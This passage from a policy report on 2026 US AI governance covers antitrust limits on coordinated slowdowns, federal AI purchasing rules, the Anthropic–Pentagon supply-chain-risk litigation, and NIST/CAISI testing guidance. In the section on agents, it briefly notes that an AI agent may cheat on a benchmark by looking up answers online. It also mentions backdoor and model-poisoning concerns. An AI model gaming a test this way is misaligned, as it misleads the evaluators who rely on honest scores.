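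Even so, secrecy explains only part of the result. A company can publish which security standard it follows, or have an outside firm confirm that it meets one, without revealing how its systems work. Most of the other commitments concern things a company would normally want to publicize, such as its tests and the rewards it offers for finding flaws. An average near half suggests that many signers either did less than they promised or did not think anyone would check.

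Researchers could not run the same study on the 2026 accord without more disclosure. They could find out whether a company had a board committee, and perhaps the name of its evaluator, but not whether the evaluator had found serious problems or whether the company had fixed them. A short public statement from each evaluator, describing the scope of its review, its main findings and what it was not allowed to see, would provide much of the missing information. The companies could agree to that at one of their regular meetings without waiting for legislation.

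### Why agreeing to slow down is legally risky

The regular meetings also raise an antitrust problem. A developer that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to one that does not, so it has a reason to delay only if its rivals do the same. Webindia123 reports that the September summit followed suggestions from technology executives that frontier development should slow down. The accord contains no promise to slow down, and companies that made one would risk violating antitrust law.

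Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. A pact between two developers not to release a new model for six months closely resembles an agreement to limit output.

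The developers would want to argue that their pact made people safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* in 1978. The society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An AI company that defended a pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making almost the same argument.

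Most safety cooperation carries much less antitrust risk. If Anthropic finds a way past its own safeguards and warns Google that it may also work on Gemini, customers lose nothing. A shared test for dangerous biological knowledge is also fairly low-risk, provided each company decides independently how to act on the score. The risk grows when companies exchange launch dates or unpublished plans, since each could then hold back a product knowing that the others would too. A joint rule that nobody releases a model until it passes the shared test is harder to classify. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to safety standards, but they look closely at whether incumbents wrote the standard to keep out a rival.

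#### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the accord, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX). They claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

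The subscribers have to show that the companies had an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, and that similar behavior by competitors is not enough. Several executives could independently call for a slowdown because the same incidents frightened them. Competitors may also jointly lobby for a law that would slow them all, which the Court has protected since a 1961 case about railroads and truckers. The subscribers would also have to show that they paid more or received less because of the agreement. The companies' conduct provides little evidence of this, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI announced a large set of new products on the day of the accord.

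The claim therefore looks weak if it rests on public statements alone. But a plaintiff who gets past the first stage of the case can demand the companies' private messages, and one who wins can recover three times the damages. For these reasons, a cautious company lawyer might well advise against a safety meeting even if it would probably be legal.

All four defendants then signed the accord and promised to meet regularly. The subscribers can now cite a written agreement, although it concerns audits and best practices and does not address the pace of development. Trump's signature would give the companies little protection if they discussed release dates at the meetings. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court answered that officials could not confer immunity by tacit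 approval, because Congress had specified how to obtain it and the companies had not followed that procedure.

#### A waiver, or guidance

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. Altman believed safety work did not need to wait for one. Both are right, but about different activities. OpenAI can audit its own controls, publish its research and warn a competitor about a flaw without anyone's permission, but agreeing with Anthropic on how long both will pause would risk violating antitrust law without a waiver. The waiver therefore matters more to companies that think safety depends on a coordinated slowdown.

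In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them opposed a formal exemption for AI safety talks but welcomed guidance from the regulators. A 1969 case supports their caution. The Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used joint research on pollution controls to delay fitting those controls to cars. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. An exemption for AI safety talks could protect a similar agreement among competitors to limit their spending on safety.

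The Justice Department can already review a company's plans and state whether it intends to sue, but such guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, who brought the September lawsuit. Congress has provided firmer protection for sharing information about cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, while it is in force, exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange this information for defensive purposes. The exemption might cover a warning about a model that attacks other computers, but probably not a discussion of whether a model deceives its developers.

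Section 708 of the Defense Production Act also gives the president an option between guidance and a new exemption. It lets him approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for the national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The Attorney General must first consult the chair of the FTC and find that no less anticompetitive agreement would reasonably achieve the purpose. Officials then monitor the companies' conduct. These conditions address much of the experts' worry about a blanket exemption. Section 708 also stays in force if the rest of the Act expires.

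The accord does not use section 708. To bring the companies' meetings under it, the president would have to find that there may be a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. He could fairly easily justify this finding for sharing information about models that break into computers. An agreement to pause commercial releases would be much harder to justify, particularly for an administration that wants American companies to move faster.

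## Government purchasing rules and exclusion from contracts

A company that sells AI to a federal agency signs a contract whose terms the agency can enforce, whereas the six companies that signed the September 2026 accord could ignore it without breaking the law. The government needs no regulatory power to set those contract terms. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government, like a private business, may decide whom it buys from and on what conditions.

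The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the president set policies for economical and efficient government purchasing. Courts disagree about how closely a policy must serve that aim. In 1979 a federal appeals court let President Carter require contractors to follow wage guidelines, but in 2021 and 2022 several courts blocked President Biden's requirement that contractors have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19. A rule about how a purchased chatbot answers questions should be easier to defend than either of those policies, because it concerns the product the government is buying.

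### One rule from order to contract

In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not manipulate its answers in favour of dogmas, with diversity, equity and inclusion listed in the order as an example. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

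The order directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write guidance but did not itself change any contract. OMB issued the guidance on 11 December 2025 as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. According to Government Executive (2025), agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal procedures, and the guidance also prompted them to revise existing contracts. In May 2026, a letter from the Department of Energy (2026) applied the guidance to that department's purchasing. According to the letter, agencies must include both principles in every new solicitation and order for a language model.

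Vendors show compliance mainly through documents. OMB wants at least an acceptable-use policy, a "card" summarising the model's training, risks and test scores, instructions for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency can also ask for evaluations or for the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that OMB told agencies not to demand model weights or similarly sensitive data.

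If a model does not comply, the vendor gets a reasonable period to fix it. If the model still does not comply, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing it, as the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) explains. A vendor that knowingly lies about compliance to get paid also risks a suit under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages.

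*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, fairly describes the result as a set of transparency requirements. Two contracting officers could easily disagree about whether an answer on immigration is neutral, but either can check whether a vendor has supplied a model card. But vendors give the documents to the buying agency, and the rule does not require anyone to publish them. OMB also exempts models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence, although it wants agencies to examine those models before using them.

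### Other terms for AI that agencies buy

OMB issued its general guidance on AI in two memoranda in April 2025. The memorandum on purchasing directs agencies to avoid dependence on a single vendor, to prefer American AI, and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. The memorandum on use requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards. A system is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects, such as whether someone receives a benefit.

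The General Services Administration has been drafting a standard clause to turn some of these policies into contract terms. The first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), was published on 6 March and would have given the government a broad licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The agency scaled this back in a revision on 17 June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revision also protects trade secrets, caps what a vendor pays for removing its system, and requires written notice and time to fix a breach before termination. The clause was still a proposal in late July (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

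Military and intelligence agencies follow separate instructions. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued on 5 June 2026, calls for AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. In ordinary technical usage, a reliable system performs its task consistently, a robust one keeps working in unfamiliar conditions or under attack, a steerable one follows its operators' directions, and a controllable one can be stopped or corrected by its operators. None of these words sets a measurable threshold, so a buyer has to turn them into contract terms, such as a maximum error rate on a named test or compliance with specific NIST guidance. They also leave open what happens when a vendor believes a system is not reliable enough for a particular military use. Anthropic and the Pentagon had already fallen out over that question.

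### The contract terms at issue

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for defence users permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

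In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

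The Pentagon argued that the law and the chain of command should decide how the military fights, and that no supplier should hold a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that operations become uncertain when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander has good reason to worry about a tool whose permitted uses might be disputed during a battle, but that is a reason to choose another supplier and does not by itself make Anthropic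 a saboteur.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk implies that Claude is a danger to the military, while compelling the company to provide it implies that the military cannot do without it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

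In a social media post the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this covered even a defence contractor that used Claude only to write marketing emails.

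### Two statutes for excluding a supplier

An agency that wants to bar a contractor normally uses suspension or debarment, which gives the contractor notice and a chance to respond. Hegseth instead based his designation on two supply-chain statutes. Lawfare's analysis found only one publicly reported earlier use of either statute, in September 2025.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
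|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage, extract data from or otherwise manipulate a product the agency buys |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

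Hegseth dated his formal determinations 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The Pentagon then told its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. It filed one in the D.C. Circuit because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 Act to go directly to that court.

### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August she decided the case largely in Anthropic's favour.

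Her first ground was the First Amendment. Anthropic had spoken publicly about the limits on military AI, a matter of public concern, and officials had tied the punishment to that speech. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael, in his memorandum justifying the designation, had complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. Lin disagreed because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years, while giving Anthropic a high security clearance, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

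The government has more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply, because forbidding private companies to trade with each other goes far beyond ending a contract. She added that the government would lose even if it did apply.

She also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by labeling Anthropic a security risk and excluding it from federal work without notice or a chance to respond. A hearing might have let Anthropic address Michael's main fear, that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. Government lawyers then said the real concern was that Anthropic could secretly poison a future version. But the Pentagon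 tests each version before using it, and any AI developer could in theory attempt the same thing.

Lin read the statute's words "adversary" and "sabotage" as aimed at covert attacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it himself. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but there was no sign that his department had considered one. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

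Lin was clear that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude at any time. The government's best answer is that ending its own purchases would not keep Claude out of systems built by its contractors. Lin found no mention of that problem in Michael's memorandum and pointed to an ordinary rule against subcontracting with debarred companies. But that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and a standard AI model might count as one. The government may therefore be less able to keep Claude out of contractors' systems with its ordinary powers than her ruling suggests.

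Lin held that Anthropic had not proved its claim that Trump lacked the authority to tell every agency to stop using its products. The agencies' orders failed instead because they punished speech and denied due process. A president who gave neutral reasons and followed the proper procedure might be able to issue a similar instruction, though laws on open competition for contracts could still restrict it.

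### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In the case under the 2018 Act, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned at the 19 May hearing whether a court could second-guess Hegseth.

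They formed the majority that upheld the exclusion on 25 September. Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) that the Pentagon had acted after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in military systems posed a risk covered by the Act, and treated balancing the risks of new technology as the Secretary's job. On the First Amendment, the court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

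The difference between the statutes explains part of the split. A court can find that "any person" might "manipulate" a product without finding that the person is an enemy. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress's own statements about the law point to a different kind of threat. Many judges give such statements little weight, so this argument may not decide the case.

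Both courts were considering the same dispute, so the statutes cannot explain their disagreement about speech. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, an agency can defend an exclusion by pointing to the contract terms a company refused, even if officials also attacked the company's public statements. Lin's approach requires the agency to prove that it would have excluded the company even if the company had stayed quiet, which gives much more protection to a supplier that publicly disagrees with the government.

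On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing. Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, which offer some support but are a small sample. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal Lin's decision as well.

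Under the current rulings, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies may buy Claude, and defence contractors may use it for unrelated business. Even while the lawsuits continued, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

### How far purchasing power reaches

As a customer, the government can ask for things that it could not require by law. A statute forcing every chatbot to be politically neutral would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, but an agency can specify how its own chatbot should answer. The government has less freedom to use a contract to control what the seller does elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution.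 The government could decide what its money paid for but could not use the money to dictate the groups' own beliefs. An agency that refused to buy a neutral government model because the developer's public chatbot had criticised the president would face a similar objection.

Contract terms also bind only companies that want to sell to the government, and a developer can satisfy them by offering a special version. Anthropic already had one, called Claude Gov, with different safeguards from its commercial models. Some vendors may prefer to apply a government requirement to every customer to avoid the cost of building a separate version. But contract terms are a weak substitute for a law because companies decide whether to extend them to the public.

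The power also does not necessarily make AI safer. A buyer can demand more testing, but the Pentagon used its position to demand that Anthropic remove two restrictions it considered essential to safety. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk. A developer that fears being labeled a risk may be slower to tell the military that its model is unfit for a task.

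Two figures in the court record suggest that most of the financial pressure on Anthropic came from the threatened loss of customers other than the Pentagon, although the record does not compare the company's federal sales with its total revenue. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least twenty times as much. It made this estimate for a lawsuit, though the government offered no evidence against it. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about the risk of being associated with it. A large developer can probably survive losing the Pentagon's direct business, but Hegseth's ban on trading with any military contractor was far more threatening, and the government concedes that no statute authorised it.

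## How NIST and CAISI set testing methods

A contract that requires a "reliable" model means little until someone decides how to measure reliability. In the federal government, NIST is mainly responsible for deciding this. It cannot inspect a company, fine it or order it to run a test, so its influence depends on others adopting its methods. For example, a contracting officer or state legislator who needs a definition of adequate testing can use NIST's for free.

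### NIST's mandate from Congress

NIST traces its mission to the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress fix the standard of weights and measures, and it has maintained measurement standards since 1901. Its AI mandate comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which directs it to advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI, including ways to test for bias in training data and applications. The Act also gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It does not give NIST a right to see any company's model.

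Presidents still have a lot of room to steer NIST's AI work. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists executive orders among the drivers of that work, along with mandates from Congress and the needs of American industry.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The institute wrote guidance on developing and using advanced AI responsibly. Its first major guidelines, AI 800-1, advised developers on how to prevent deliberate misuse of their models. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) invited comments on a second draft until March 2025, but NIST appears never to have issued a final version.

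In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for regulation, although the institute had never had the power to regulate. Its mission also changed. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying AI securely, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

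The centre changed its name again after Trump's September 2026 order on vocabulary. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most of its guidance and agreements use the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing. It writes guidelines, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors in foreign models and represents the United States abroad in opposing regulation it considers burdensome. This last duty is in tension with the others, because a body that argues against foreign testing rules has a reason to keep its own methods undemanding.

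CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. CAISI still had no permanent head in early November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics could shape the findings, while others think the connection could bring the centre more attention and money. It would be easier to quietly change an unpublished test result than a guideline that outsiders have already read in draft.

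No statute established CAISI, so a commerce secretary could rename it again or close it. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write CAISI into law. The House Science Committee approved the bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### How CAISI drafted its benchmark guidance

CAISI's main guidance on running tests is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers automated tests, in which a computer sets the tasks and scores the answers.

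CAISI released the first public draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026. In it, CAISI asked which practices were most useful, what was missing or wrong, and when other kinds of test would work better. Anyone could email comments until 31 March. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a group of civil rights and civil society organisations praised the effort to make evaluations valid and reproducible and asked CAISI to strengthen and expand it.

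After the comment period, staff decide what to change and publish either another draft or a final text. CAISI had apparently done neither by early December, eight months after comments closed. It also said it did not plan to publish the comments. An agency writing a binding regulation must respond to significant comments, and a court can strike the regulation down if the agency ignores them. NIST has no such duty when it writes guidance, so it can move faster, but outsiders cannot easily tell whose advice it took.

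The draft is for anyone who tests AI systems, including companies that use models made by others. It divides the work into three stages, which a bank choosing between two chatbots might follow like this:

1. **Define the objective and choose benchmarks.** The bank decides what it needs to know, perhaps how often each chatbot gives customers wrong information about fees. A famous benchmark of graduate-level science questions would not tell it that.
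2. **Implement and run the evaluation.** The bank gives both chatbots the same instructions, tools and number of attempts. It also reads some of the transcripts, because a scoring program may mark "$7.00" wrong when its answer key has "$7".
3. **Analyse and report the results.** The bank calculates how much the scores could vary by chance, records enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, and limits its conclusions to what it tested.

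Evaluators often neglect the third stage. One popular science benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 questions. If a model answers 80 per cent correctly, the standard error, a measure of how far chance might move the score, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 198) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 74 to 86 per cent. A rival model that scored 84 per cent might therefore be no better. Comparing the two models question by question would usually narrow the uncertainty, because both answered the same easy and hard questions.

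A companion report, AI 800-3, recommends a more precise method called a generalised linear mixed model. A simple version estimates the probability *p* that a particular model answers a particular question correctly:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability of the model + easiness of the question

The method treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger set of similar ones. An evaluator can then estimate how well a model would do on questions outside the benchmark, as well as on those it has answered. NIST tried the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and concluded that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It cannot correct for a benchmark whose questions are irrelevant to what the evaluator wants to measure.

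CAISI acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, and other documents cover some of what they miss.

| Document | Subject | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Preventing misuse of powerful models | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | First draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of benchmark scores | Published early 2026 |
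| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems in use | Published March 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | First draft, 24 November 2026 |

For AI 800-4, CAISI held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring. NIST (2026) found repeated calls for guidance on studying AI systems in real use and tracking incidents. The report describes the need for this guidance but doesn't yet provide it.

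NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI. A benchmark might show that a model can answer questions about growing bacteria, while an uplift study would measure whether novices with the model do better at a related task than novices without it, which is closer to what a government wants to know. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

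AI 800-2 is still a draft, but evaluators already refer to it. In July 2026, a network of government AI institutes from several countries published advice on evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). It lists AI 800-2 among the guides for testing AI agents, which use software tools and carry out long tasks. The draft can therefore affect practice abroad while NIST can still change it.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

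NIST's best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, covers much more than testing. NIST published it in January 2023, eighteen months after its first request for information, and issued a concept paper and two drafts in between. The framework groups an organisation's work under four headings. *Govern* means deciding who is responsible for AI risks, *map* means working out how a system will be used and whom it could harm, *measure* means testing and tracking the risks, and *manage* means choosing which to reduce first. A hospital could use the framework for a program that reads X-rays, and a developer could use it for a frontier model. It sets no passing scores. In July 2024 NIST added a profile, a supplement that applies the framework to generative AI, with suggested actions on risks such as false answers and help with weapons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration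 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST had apparently not published a revised version by early December 2026. Congress's instruction to NIST to support ways of testing for bias remains law.

### Work on AI agents

Agents are harder to test because they take actions as well as answer questions. An agent with internet access might look up a benchmark's answers online, and CAISI's staff have written about this kind of cheating. In early 2026 CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which encourages industry to develop standards and open-source protocols to help agents act securely for their users and work with software from different companies. An agent that books a flight, for instance, needs a way to prove to the airline's system whom it represents and how much it may spend. If each developer invents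 its own method, the airline must support them all, and attackers have more places to look for weaknesses.

CAISI is also studying what discourages organisations in healthcare, finance and education from using agents. Stevie Bergman, who heads its work on applied systems, wants to equip these organisations to evaluate products themselves, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026). In October, CAISI joined the NSA and other agencies in advising organisations on how to prepare for incidents during training and testing, as the NSA (2026) announced. On 9 November, NIST (2026) issued a draft classification of attacks on AI systems that focuses on agents. These documents provide advice and common terms but do not yet include a pass-or-fail test for agents.

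### Guidance and consensus standards

Most NIST documents are guidance, though people often call them standards. NIST takes comments and then decides the text itself. A voluntary consensus standard comes from a body in which companies, governments, researchers and other interested parties must agree.

The main AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It specifies how an organisation should manage its AI work, including how to assign responsibility, assess risks and audit the results. Outside auditors can certify a company against it, whereas NIST offers no certificate for its framework. The certificate shows that a company has a management process, not that any of its models passed a safety test. Neither the standard nor NIST's framework is binding by itself.

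The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use consensus standards unless a standard would be unlawful or impractical for their purpose, in which case the head of the agency must explain the choice to OMB. One aim was to stop agencies from writing their own costly specifications for things that industry had already standardised. OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, sets out how agencies should apply the law. It defines a consensus body by its openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals procedure and consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. An agency that wanted its AI suppliers to have a management system would therefore have to consider ISO/IEC 42001 before writing its own requirements.

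The preference has less effect on tests for dangerous abilities, because few mature consensus standards cover them. An international standard commonly takes about three years, and developers may release several generations of models in that time. NIST can publish a draft within months, so its guidance fills the gap. It also tries to speed up the standards bodies by writing "zero drafts", preliminary texts for them to develop. NIST represents the American government in international standards discussions too, and regards China's growing involvement as a reason to take part (NIST, 2025). A method that starts as NIST guidance can therefore become an international standard, though other countries may change it first.

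### Four routes from guidance to duty

**A statute can refer to NIST guidance.** Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone who deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk-management policy that considers the latest NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. A utility could probably depart from a framework for good reasons after considering it, but ignoring all of them would break the law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety plans, but it does not name a NIST document.

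**A contract can make NIST guidance mandatory.** Defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information must follow NIST's security guidance, SP 800-171, because a standard clause in their contracts incorporates it. They also report a compliance score between −203 and 110. One contractor, MORSECORP, reported 104 in 2021. The following year an outside consultant calculated the true score as −142, but the company did not correct its report for almost a year. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act. NIST had no part in enforcing the guidance. AI 800-2, NIST's guidance on AI testing, could become binding and be enforced in the same way if agencies put it into contracts. According to NIST, CAISI already has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluations of AI that agencies may buy.

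**A state law can protect companies that follow NIST guidance.** The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as intentionally encouraging self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers its violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The profile is voluntary, but this defence gives companies a good legal reason to adopt it.

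**A court can treat NIST's guidance as evidence of reasonable care.** In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2002), a child had broken her leg on a school's climbing bars. The trial judge kept the jury from hearing about playground guidelines from a federal safety agency and a private standards body because neither bound the school. South Carolina's Supreme Court held that the jury should have heard about them, since they helped to show what a careful school would do. Someone injured by an AI system could use NIST's guidance in the same way, though no court is known to have accepted it as the standard of care for a frontier model. Following the guidance would help a developer's defense, but the developer might still be held liable. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt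 a precaution.

The Montana and Texas laws refer to the most recent version of NIST's text. If the administration revises the framework or the profile, it will change what companies in both states have to consider or can rely on, without a vote in either legislature. NIST has no regulatory power, but this gives it influence over state law that a president can use.

### Testing agreements with developers

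CAISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. In August 2024 its predecessor signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered research on how to measure and reduce risks. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

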